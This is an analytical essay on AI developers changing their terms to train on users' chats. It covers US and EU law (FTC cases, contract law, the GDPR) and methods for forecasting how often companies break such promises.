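Coding agents could make users' data much more valuable. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 real sessions, each containing the programmer's prompts, the agent's replies and a record of actions such as file edits and commands. An AI developer with this data can see what the programmer wanted, what the agent tried and where it went wrong.

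A developer can often see the result of a conversation too. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers, averaging about 13 prompts and 111 agent actions each. Users corrected, interrupted or reported a failure in half of all turns, and only 59% of the agents' code remained in the versions that programmers saved. Whether programmers keep the code is a better sign of quality than a thumbs up, because they have to work with what they keep, though they also keep quick fixes that they know are bad.

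Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge finished work. Dong and colleagues call such data a "strategic moat", an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy. Their employer sells a coding assistant, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is plausible because much of what programmers know about their companies' systems never appears on the public web.

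Developers would have less reason to collect this data if automatic tests could judge more of the work, if simulated users became realistic enough to train on, or if agents made so few mistakes that users rarely had anything to correct. Until then, volunteers could supply some of what developers need. Programmers who had opted in to sharing their logs supplied more than a quarter of the sessions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. But that was only 5,785 sessions over about four months, while Cursor collects billions of tokens from its users for each update.

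## What the law allows when terms change

The programmers who objected to Gracenote's licence had little law to rely on. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought its first case over a changed privacy policy in 2004, three years after Gracenote began refusing unlicensed programs. That case concerned personal information, which does not include a list of song titles. Chatbot conversations contain a lot of personal information, so a developer that wants to use them more has to consider consumer protection law, contract law and, in Europe, a general data protection law.

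### Deception and unfairness

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The main federal limit on changed terms is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive and unfair business practices.

A company deceives consumers if it misleads them about something that matters to their decisions. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A developer can avoid deception by describing a new use of data accurately. The same use may still be unfair if it covers data people have already handed over, because they can no longer withhold it.

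### Gateway Learning

Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading courses, promised in its privacy policy that it did not "sell, rent or loan" customers' personal information without their explicit consent, and that it did not give anyone information about children under 13. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004), in April 2003 the company began renting out customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and purchase histories, along with their children's age ranges and gender. On 20 June it posted a new policy that allowed it to share names, addresses and phone numbers unless the customer objected. It alerted no one to the change and kept renting out the old data until about 1 July.

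The FTC alleged three separate violations. It said that renting out the data was deceptive because it broke the original promise, and that failing to tell customers about the change was deceptive because the old policy had promised to notify them. It also said that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was unfair.

Gateway settled without admitting to breaking the law. Under the FTC's order, it could not share information collected before 20 June 2003 unless the customer opted in, and after any later material change it needed the same consent for data it had already collected. Howard Beales, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said in the FTC's announcement, "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played." Gateway's own policy had offered customers only an opt-out if its practices changed, so the FTC demanded more than the company had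 promised.

The company also had to pay $4,608, which was what it had earned from the rentals. A penalty that only takes back the gain is a weak deterrent. If G is the gain and p is the chance that a regulator acts, then

expected result = G − pG = (1 − p)G

The company's expected gain is positive unless it is certain to be caught. Legal fees and bad publicity reduce that gain, but a large company might accept both.

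### Facebook's click-through notice

In December 2009 Facebook made some profile information public, including friend lists, even for users who had restricted it. Facebook overrode the choice of about 586,000 people who had blocked their friends' apps from seeing any of their profile information.

Facebook made every user click through several pages about the change, which offered "more control" and a chance to keep the "Old Settings" for ten types of information. The FTC's complaint, published in *Federal Trade Commission Decisions*, alleged that these pages were deceptive because they did not adequately disclose that some of the old restrictions would stop working. It also alleged that applying the change to existing information without informed consent was unfair.

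The FTC's final order (2012) required Facebook to give clear notice and get users' "affirmative express consent" before sharing their restricted information with third parties beyond what their settings allowed. Each violation could cost Facebook up to $16,000 a day. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the order, so a company's second offence can cost far more than its first.

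The case means an AI developer cannot rely on a pop-up that leaves out the important part. But the consent rule in Facebook's order concerned sharing with third parties, so even an identical rule would not clearly stop a developer from training its own model on its users' chats.

### Everalbum and the deletion of models

The Everalbum case is closer to AI training. Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app, and in 2017 it added a feature that grouped pictures by the faces in them. The FTC alleged that from July 2018 to April 2019 the company told users it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on, although it was already on for most users and they could not turn it off. Everalbum also used millions of faces from users' photos to develop face recognition technology that it sold to businesses. It promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept them.

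*In the Matter of Everalbum, Inc.* concerned a false promise more than a change of terms, but the remedy matters for any developer that trains on data without permission. The FTC's order gave the company 90 days to delete any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from users of its Ever app. Before training face recognition on users' data again, Everalbum had to explain the use separately from its privacy policy and get express consent. The FTC made the settlement final in May 2021.

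Deleting a model can cost much more than giving up the gain from the disputed data. If M is the value of everything else in the model, then

expected result = (1 − p)G − pM

If G is 9 and M is 91, breaking the promise is profitable only when the chance of being caught is below 9%. The words "in part" make M large, because the company could lose the whole model over a small amount of improper data.

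For the same reason, the FTC might hesitate to use this remedy against a leading chatbot. Deleting a face recognition model mainly hurts its owner and business customers, but deleting the model behind ChatGPT would disrupt hundreds of millions of people. King and colleagues counted three companies that the FTC had ordered to delete both personal data and the algorithms trained on it, none of which was a large chatbot developer.

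The OkCupid case shows how slow enforcement can be. In 2014 the dating site gave Clarifai, an AI company in which OkCupid's founders had invested, access to nearly three million users' photos. The FTC alleged that this broke OkCupid's privacy policy. In March 2026 it announced a settlement that barred OkCupid and its affiliate Match from misrepresenting their privacy practices. The announced terms did not require any models to be deleted. Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, said in April that it had deleted the photos and the models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OkCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Reuters also noted that the FTC had no authority to impose penalties for the alleged violations.

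Most AI models stay in use for much less than twelve years, so a developer facing that delay could have replaced a disputed model several times before anyone ordered it to delete one.

### The 2024 warning

In a blog post on 13 February 2024, FTC staff warned AI companies that it "may be unfair or deceptive" to start using consumers' data for AI training and tell them only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to the terms. The post cited Gateway and a 2023 case against a genetic testing company. That company paid $75,000 and had to destroy some of its stored DNA samples, according to *Again, AI Does Not Change The Law* (2024), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

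The warning left companies considerable freedom to change their terms. Crowell & Moring advised them to notify new and existing customers of changes and not to apply those changes retroactively. A developer that announces new terms clearly and applies them only to later chats can follow that advice and still get a large new source of training data.

The post is also only guidance, not a rule, so the FTC would still have to prove a violation of Section 5 in each case. The agency's priorities have since changed. The law firm Perkins Coie described the FTC as less focused in 2025 on the use of personal information for model training. In January 2026 Chris Mufarrige, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in its plans for new rules, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Signals Pause on AI Regulation* (2026). The FTC had also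 removed at least three older AI posts, as Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI* reported. But removing a post does not change the statute, and Mufarrige said of the OkCupid case that the FTC "enforces the privacy promises that companies make".

At an oversight hearing, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson called Section 5 "not the ideally suited tool" for the modern data economy and urged Congress to keep working on a national privacy law, according to the law firm Kelley Drye. Section 5 mostly holds companies to what they have said, so it gives the agency little to enforce against a developer that made few promises or has trained on chats by default since it launched.

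By early December 2026, the FTC appears to have brought no case against a large chatbot developer over changed training terms. It was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but over safety incidents, as far as is publicly known. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed both companies. The FTC also requested marketing materials in the subpoenas, which were more than 50 pages each, according to International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic as AI Safety Incidents Trigger Consumer Protection* (2026), so the investigation could still extend to what the companies told users about their data.

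States and private plaintiffs have gone further. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging mainly that it misled people about safety, but also that it collected and used children's data without proper consent (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A day earlier, a mother and her two children had filed a proposed class action that specifically challenges the use of children's data for training, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*. Another proposed class action alleges that OpenAI misled users about privacy because people at outside companies review their chats, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. These cases test whether users ever gave valid consent, and none is mainly about a later change of terms.

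### When continued use counts as agreement

Some companies' terms, including Anthropic's, treat continued use as agreement to new terms. Before enforcing such a clause, US courts generally ask whether the user had reasonable notice of the new terms and then did something that showed agreement.

In *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), a phone company posted new terms on its website, and a customer kept making calls without knowing about them. A federal appeals court held that the new terms did not bind the customer, because people have no duty to keep checking a website for changes. In *Jackson v. Amazon* (2023), the same court refused to apply new terms to a delivery driver. Amazon said it had emailed the terms to its drivers but could not show that the email gave adequate notice.

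A pop-up that every user must answer, like Anthropic's in 2025, would probably meet this test, but revising the terms page without announcing it probably would not, whatever the old contract said about continued use. California courts can also refuse to enforce a change that goes beyond what the parties had in mind when they agreed that one side could revise the terms. A California appeals court took this view in *Badie v. Bank of America* (1998), after the bank used a change-of-terms clause to add compulsory arbitration to customers' accounts.

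Winning this argument may not help an individual user much, because it is hard to put a price on the use of one person's chats in training, and few people would sue over it alone. A valid contract also does not protect the company from the FTC, which acted against Facebook even though all of Facebook's users had clicked through its notice.

California's privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, fills part of the gap. According to King and colleagues, it lets residents see, correct and delete their personal information, limit some uses of sensitive information and stop companies from selling or sharing their data. It also bars companies from treating people worse for using these rights. But it gives residents no general right to stop a company from training its own model on their chats, which the company can do without selling the conversations to anyone.

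The law requires a company to give notice before it uses personal information for a purpose incompatible with the one it disclosed at collection. Under regulations that California adopted in 2023, the company also needs consent if the new use goes beyond what the average consumer would reasonably expect. Someone who chatted under a promise of no training has a good argument that training was unexpected, and a much stronger one than someone who joined a service that always trained on chats.

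Since 2025, the definition of personal information in California's privacy law has included information held in AI systems that can output it. This strengthens the case for applying deletion requests to trained models, though removing one person's data from a model is still technically difficult. State officials are mainly responsible for enforcement, because individuals can usually sue under the law only over data breaches.

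### Purpose limitation, consent and legitimate interest in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, requires a company to have a legal basis for every use of personal data, even if it never promised anything. A US company can usually use personal data however it likes unless a particular law or its own promise prevents it.

Under purpose limitation, a company may collect personal data only for specified purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. To judge compatibility, the company must consider the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which people gave the data, how sensitive the data is, the likely consequences for them, and any safeguards. It must also tell people about the new purpose before using their data for it.

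Consent is one possible legal basis. It must be a free, specific and informed choice, expressed through a clear action. In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's highest court ruled that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. A user who leaves a training setting on by default has therefore not validly consented.

Another basis, legitimate interest, does not require consent. The company must have a lawful interest, must need the data to pursue it, and must show that users' interests and rights do not outweigh its own. People can object to the processing, so in practice this can look much like an opt-out, except that the company has to justify using the data by default, and a regulator or court can reject the justification.

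EU data protection regulators agreed in December 2024 that legitimate interest could be a legal basis for AI training, depending on the facts. They added that a national regulator could order the deletion of an unlawfully trained model as a last resort. The GDPR also allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, which can be far more than Gateway's $4,608.

### Meta's plan to train on public posts

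In 2024 Meta told European users of Facebook and Instagram that it would train AI on their public posts, including those from past years, unless they objected, citing legitimate interest as its legal basis. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries. Meta paused the plan in June at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its main EU privacy regulator.

Meta returned in April 2025 with a revised plan to use adults' public posts and comments, along with people's questions to its Meta AI chatbot, from 27 May. The plan excluded private messages with friends and family. Users received notices with a link to an objection form. The Irish regulator had pressed for clearer notices, a simpler form and more time to object. In May it let the plan go ahead but required Meta to report on how well its safeguards worked.

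A German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an emergency order to stop Meta from training AI on users' public posts. The court refused on 23 May 2025. It found, on a preliminary view, that Meta had a legitimate interest in training AI and no equally effective but less intrusive way to do it. In weighing users' interests, the court emphasised that the posts were already public, that Meta would remove direct identifiers such as names and email addresses, and that users could object or make their posts private. It also rejected an argument that Meta would breach the EU's Digital Markets Act by combining data from different services.

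Hamburg's data protection commissioner had opened an urgent procedure against Meta but dropped it a few days later. In August 2025 another German court, in Schleswig, rejected a similar application from SOMI, a Dutch foundation. The court saw no urgency and did not decide whether the training was lawful. The two court decisions came from emergency proceedings, so they did not settle that question.

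The Cologne ruling is still striking because the plan covered old posts. Someone who shared a public photo in 2012 could not have expected it to train a language model, yet the court accepted an opt-out as enough. The ruling gives less support to a company that wants to train on private chats, because the posts' public availability was one of the court's main reasons. A court that applied the same balancing test to a conversation about an illness could easily reach the opposite result.

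European law may also become more permissive. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a provision to the GDPR that would explicitly allow developers to rely on legitimate interest for AI training, while giving people an unconditional right to object.

### Three ways to change the terms

The table compares three changes by a company that had previously promised not to train on its users' chats.

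| Change | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent notice, later chats only | Usually lawful if the notice is accurate | Lawful only with a legal basis, which may be legitimate interest |
| Silent edit, old chats included | Probably unfair, and deceptive if the company had promised notice | Unlawful without notice, and the company also needs a legal basis and a compatible purpose or new consent |
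| Training switch already on | Usually lawful for later chats if the company discloses it clearly | Not valid consent, but possibly acceptable as an opt-out under legitimate interest |

Anthropic's 2025 change combined a prominent notice with a pre-set switch. Under US law, the change is weakest where it applies to old chats that users reopened. Gateway had to get opt-in consent before applying new terms to old data, and it is doubtful that clicking "accept" next to a pre-set switch would count as opting in. Anthropic could answer that each user saw the notice and chose to resume the chat. The Gateway order bound only Gateway, so the FTC would have to bring a new case to hold Anthropic to the same requirement.

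OpenAI's November 2026 reversal on chats that use connected medical records raises a similar question. If OpenAI applied the new terms to earlier conversations without asking users, it did much the same thing as Gateway, with more sensitive data. If it applied them only to later conversations, the FTC would have a harder case to make.

### Whether the law prevents the change or reshapes it

Applying new terms to old data has become much riskier, which supports the view that the law has made the old pattern unlikely. A developer that copied Gateway today could face the FTC, state attorneys general, European regulators and class actions at once, and could lose a model as well as money. Companies also seem to adjust their behaviour to local law. In May 2018, the month the GDPR took effect, Everalbum began letting users choose whether to use face recognition if they were in the EU or in Illinois,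 Texas or Washington, three states with laws on biometric data. Users elsewhere didn't get that choice until April 2019. Anthropic's decision to leave dormant chats out of its new terms is consistent with such caution, though the company may have had other reasons.

Leaving old chats out of training limits a chatbot developer very little, because it depends less on old contributions than Gracenote did. The developer can notify users of the new terms, turn on training by default for new chats, and soon have plenty of data to use. Under US law, this can be legal even if most users never read the notice.

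The reply fits the American record better. Anthropic and GitHub both loosened their terms openly, with notice and an opt-out, and neither had faced an FTC case over it by December 2026. The law has probably made silent, retroactive changes rarer, which weakens the prediction about old data, but it has done little to stop companies from loosening terms for new data. Europe could turn out differently because regulators there can reject the default itself, however clearly the company announces it. The decisions on Meta suggest that regulators and courts will tolerate an opt-out for public posts, but a developer would find it much harder to defend one for private conversations.

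## How much a few well-known cases can predict

Gracenote, Gateway Learning and Anthropic are easy to cite because they changed their terms and people wrote about it. Companies that kept their terms gave people much less to write about. How much the well-known cases can predict depends on whether a forecaster uses them to show that a change can happen, explain why it happened, or estimate how often it happens.

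### Possibility, cause and frequency

One case is enough to show that something can happen. Gracenote showed that a company could close a CD database built by volunteers and outlast their anger. For chatbots, Anthropic's 2025 move from opt-in to opt-out is more direct evidence that such a change can happen.

Finding a cause requires a comparison. The sale of a database may make enclosure more likely, but two cases can't show by how much. CDDB lost its free download within months of its sale to Escient, while Amazon bought IMDb in the same year and waited nineteen years before cutting the downloadable lists. Adobe's different treatment of subscribers and stock photographers is better evidence about causes.

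Estimating how often companies change their terms requires a base rate, the share of all comparable companies that made the change, including those nobody wrote about. A longer list of companies that changed their terms doesn't provide one, because it still leaves out those that could have changed and did not. People who make the enclosure argument tend to go from "CDDB and IMDb did it" to "AI developers probably will" without estimating this share.

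### Choosing the class

A forecaster using similar cases picks a class of companies, calculates the share that made the change within a fixed period, and adjusts for anything unusual about the company in question. Most of the difficulty is in picking the class.

The largest possible reference class is all websites, but most of them hold no unpaid contributions worth taking. Volunteer databases are a closer comparison. CDDB and IMDb restricted access to their data, while Wikipedia, OpenStreetMap, MusicBrainz and freedb did not, so two in six did (33%). But freedb and MusicBrainz exist only because CDDB closed, so it would also be reasonable to exclude them, which raises the rate to two in four (50%).

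Venture-funded services may well break their promises at a higher rate, because their investors expect a return. This class would include Reddit and Stack Overflow but not the foundations. It would also include many start-ups that failed before collecting anything valuable, and the rate depends heavily on whether the forecaster counts those start-ups as having kept their promises or excludes them.

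AI developers are the closest class and the smallest. Anthropic, GitHub and Atlassian each had a narrower rule and loosened it, which is three out of three. A standard correction for small samples, Laplace's rule, treats every possible rate as equally likely before the count begins:

estimated rate = (changes + 1) / (companies + 2) = (3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 80%

Even 80% is too high, because all three companies attracted attention by changing their terms. A fair count would also include every small developer that promised not to train on chats and kept that promise unnoticed.

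### How reporting distorts the count

An invented example shows how far attention can mislead. Of 100 platforms, 20 change their terms and 80 keep them. Journalists report 80% of the changes but only 5% of the kept promises:

reported changes = 20 × 0.80 = 16

reported kept promises = 80 × 0.05 = 4

A reader who collects every story finds 16 changes among 20 platforms. Although every story is accurate, the apparent rate is 80%, four times the true rate of 20%.

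A reader who knew how often journalists report each outcome could undo the distortion:

true odds = apparent odds × (share of kept promises reported / share of changes reported)

true odds = (16 / 4) × (0.05 / 0.80) = 0.25

Odds of 0.25 mean one change for every four kept promises, which matches the true rate of 20%. In practice, nobody knows the reporting shares, and the result is sensitive to them. If journalists reported 20% of kept promises instead of 5%, the apparent rate would fall to 50%.

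EFF makes a similar point about the whole internet. Large services can pay publicists, and their failures are as visible as their successes, but smaller stories are "harder to see" whether they end well or badly.

Well-known cases can also understate how often companies break their promises, because some companies change their terms without telling anyone. Zoom's clause went largely unnoticed for five months. LinkedIn did not announce a change to its US privacy policy on using data for AI training, according to Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026). Famous cases probably still overstate the frequency overall, but nobody can be sure without a count that doesn't depend on the news.

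### Studies with a real denominator

Several research teams have collected privacy policies whether or not they had caused a scandal. *Privacy Policies over Time* (2020) gathered more than a million policies from over 130,000 websites. Popular sites revised theirs more often, and revisions jumped in 2018, when the GDPR took effect. The collection still favours well-known companies, because the researchers obtained a policy for 37% of the archived homepages of the thousand most popular sites but for under 10% of those from sites without a popularity rank. They measured how much the text changed but did not assess who benefited from the changes.

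Wagner (2022), in *Privacy Policies Across the Ages*, studied 56,416 policy texts from 1996 to 2021. Between 2005 and 2017, about 20% of sites changed at least one sentence in any given month. If every site had the same chance each month, then

share changing at least once a year = 1 − 0.8^12 = 93%

The real share is lower, because some sites revise their policies constantly and others hardly ever do. Still, a prediction that a company will change its policy is very likely to be right, so a forecaster learns almost nothing when it is.

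Wagner used software to label what the policies allowed, and the results were mixed. Over about a decade, policies offered opt-ins less often for data that users enter themselves, and more of them described collecting people's locations. But the share of policies that described passing identifiable data to third parties fell from 61% in 2009 to 48% in 2021. Wagner suspects vaguer wording explains part of that fall. The later version of *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (Wagner, 2023) also reports less data collection after the GDPR.

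These percentages compare all the policies from one year with all the policies from another, so they show only net change. If 30 sites loosened a term and 20 tightened it, the total would change by ten, and a reader could not tell that 50 sites had changed the term. New sites joining the sample can also change the total, even if no existing site changes its policy.

*PolicyLR* (2024) compared the policies of 31 apps before and after the GDPR. Microsoft's policy barely changed. In one example the paper highlighted, the change favoured users by letting them have data deleted on request.

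Software licences provide the closest thing to a count of which way companies change their terms. Of 264 mass-market consumer licences, 39% changed at least one term materially between 2003 and 2010, and the average licence became more favourable to the seller. Younger, larger and growing companies were more likely to make changes, which fits the idea that terms loosen as a company grows. But these licences covered the use of a program, and few sellers of boxed software collected their customers' conversations.

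The best long-run record of AI developers' privacy policies comes from *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, by Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025). They began with 19 developers, kept the 11 with widely used models and documents in English, and collected 74 versions of privacy policies from nine of them, including 22 from OpenAI. For Google and Meta, they used only separate AI documents, because those companies' main policies cover the whole company.

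Tao and colleagues found 3,463 sentence-level edits between versions, about 50 per revision. They conclude that the scope of training on user data is expanding. The French developer Mistral, for example, once stated that it "does not collect private or customer data". In December 2023, when it launched new products, it replaced this statement with a description of what it collects. Other edits helped users. After Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI explained its training more fully and gave people more control over it.

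Tao and colleagues sorted the edits by subject but did not count how many were more or less permissive. Their data also ends in August 2025, just before Anthropic's change took effect.

Open Terms Archive, which records online services' terms and compares each version with the last, could fill this gap. One of its collections covered generative AI services from September 2023 to December 2025 and grew to 48 services and 141 documents. A newer one, started in November 2025, checks 12 services twice a day. The project's *Impact Statistics* page covers services, documents and detected changes, but not whether the changes favoured users.

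Naidu (2026), one of the project's analysts, concludes in *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* that large technology companies collected more data for AI training in 2025. Naidu's examples also show how hard it is to decide what counts as one case. LinkedIn extended AI training from users in the United States to users in the EU, Britain, Canada and elsewhere, with an opt-out. Meta began using people's conversations with its AI tools to personalise advertisements, except in the EU, Britain and South Korea. A researcher could count Meta's change as one loosening of its terms, or as one loosening and three exceptions.

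The project's 2026 study of how four social platforms announce updates lists 14 changes, only two of which, both LinkedIn's, offered an opt-out. But the researchers picked examples to show different kinds of notice, and found some through press reports, so this list can't be used to estimate how often platforms offer an opt-out either.

A better count may come from legal scholarship. *The Fine Print Is Anything but Sticky* (Ireland and Beelen, 2026) presents a collection of 25 years of platforms' terms of use, and notes that almost nobody had been able to study how such contracts change. There appears to be no figure yet for the share of companies that loosened a promise about training within a given period, which is the figure that matters most here.

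### Projects that kept their terms

Wikipedia and MusicBrainz have stayed open for more than two decades. Both have a non-profit owner, an open licence and downloadable copies, and any of these could be the reason.

| Project | Owner | Licence on contributions | Full copies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDDB | Company | None stated for the data in 1997 | Free until 1998 | Access restricted |
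| IMDb | Company | Company reserved its rights | Free, then cut in 2017 | Website free, bulk data restricted |
| Stack Overflow | Company | CC BY-SA | Free, with a condition since 2024 | Posts open, bulk copying harder |
| MusicBrainz | Non-profit | Public domain for most data | Free | Open |
| Wikipedia | Non-profit | CC BY-SA | Free | Open |

Since the two projects that stayed fully open share all three features, comparing them cannot show which feature kept them open. Stack Overflow is a more useful case because its owner had a strong commercial reason to close the archive but could not withdraw the Creative Commons licence, so it could restrict only the convenient download.

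A copy without a licence protected contributors less, as happened under IMDb's copying policy. Material with both can outlive the service, as freedb's data has at Gnudb.

A licence and a copy raise L in the inequality G > L + C, because they let contributors leave with the collection. A non-profit owner has less use for G, since it has no shareholders to pay. But it still needs money, and even MusicBrainz releases part of its data only for non-commercial use.

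The features may also reflect the founders' intentions more than they cause a project to stay open. Founders determined to keep a project open tend to choose a foundation, a free licence and public downloads together, and might have kept it open without them. Testing this would require projects that adopted one of the features for an unrelated reason.

### Whether AI developers have made similar commitments

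One clause in AI developers' terms, which says that users own what they type, looks like an open licence. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), a comparison of coding services, shows that this clause settles little about how AI developers may reuse that content. Replit, which hosts programs that people write in a browser, may train language models on content in public apps. JetBrains draws a clearer line between what users own and anonymous statistics about how they use the product.

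*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, 2026) examined six generative AI services from an EU consumer's perspective. The providers used people's data for training by default and kept wide discretion over other uses of inputs and outputs. These terms are close to the opposite of an irrevocable licence, which limits the owner as well as the public.

Wikipedia's safeguards also would not work well for chatbots. An open licence on private conversations would let strangers publish them. A user who downloads old chats can read them elsewhere but cannot rebuild the model that learned from them. Non-profit control does not guarantee that a company will keep chats out of training. A non-profit controlled OpenAI in 2023, when the company was already training on consumers' chats by default.

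A closer equivalent would be a contractual promise to ask again before using old data in a new way. Wagner found that among website policies that promised to notify users of changes, 12% offered a new opt-in, 34% gave no choice and the rest did not specify. OpenAI and Anthropic rely on notice and continued use instead. Business customers get closer to such a commitment, because a fixed-term contract can hold the developer to its rules until renewal.

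### When developers copy one another

Three developers that loosen their terms within a year are weaker evidence than three independent cases if each was watching the others, as GitHub's appeal to industry practice suggests.

Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size. If n companies' decisions have an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, then

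effective number of cases = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With three companies and an invented correlation of 0.5, the result is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5, so a forecaster would learn about as much from the three changes as from one and a half independent ones.

Developers also seem to copy one another's wording. Tao and colleagues compared Anthropic's March 2023 clause about feedback with one that xAI published in October 2024 and found heavy overlap, with "Grok" in place of "Claude". They suspect that Alibaba borrowed from Anthropic too. The borrowers made small edits, one of which removed model training from the stated purposes, so developers with similar clauses may still use feedback differently.

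Some evidence points against a strong herd effect. Tao and colleagues found that most bursts of edits followed events at a single company, such as a product launch or an investigation, and that few events were followed by edits across the industry. They compared the dates of events and edits but did not test whether the events caused the edits.

Copying can still justify more confidence in a forecast about the next developer. If all its rivals train by default, a company that still asks for consent can see that they lost few users and that few people opt out. In a survey of 211 chatbot users that Tao and colleagues cite, only 7% had opted out of training.

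### A forecast that can fail

A useful forecast specifies a company, a promise, a date and a result that an outsider can observe. These examples use promises that were in force in late 2026.

| Company | Promise | Date | Result that would count as a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No training by default on business customers' inputs and outputs | 31 December 2027 | Its commercial terms allow such training unless the customer refuses |
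| GitHub | No training on Copilot Business or Enterprise data | 31 December 2027 | Its terms allow training on either plan's data by default |
| OpenAI | No training on medical records connected to ChatGPT | 31 December 2027 | Its health notice allows training on the records themselves |

The date matters because small yearly risks add up. If a company has a 10% chance of breaking a promise each year, then

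chance within five years = 1 − 0.9^5 = 41%

Two forecasters may therefore agree even if one expects the promise to hold next year and the other gives it little better than even odds of holding for five years.

The forecaster should also decide beforehand how to count doubtful cases. In the table, for instance, a data-sharing setting turned on by default would count as a change, but a voluntary programme that pays businesses for their data would not. Written terms are the easiest result to check, but a company can find a new use for an old permission without changing them, as Reddit did when it licensed its archive.

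Each forecast needs a probability, which the Brier score can then grade:

score = (probability − result)²

The result is 1 if the change happens and 0 if not, and lower scores are better. Someone who gives a change a 20% chance scores 0.04 if the company keeps its promise and 0.64 if it breaks it. One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so the list should be long. The forecaster also has to set the list in advance and include companies that seem unlikely to make news, because adding companies after they make headlines would reintroduce the reporting bias.
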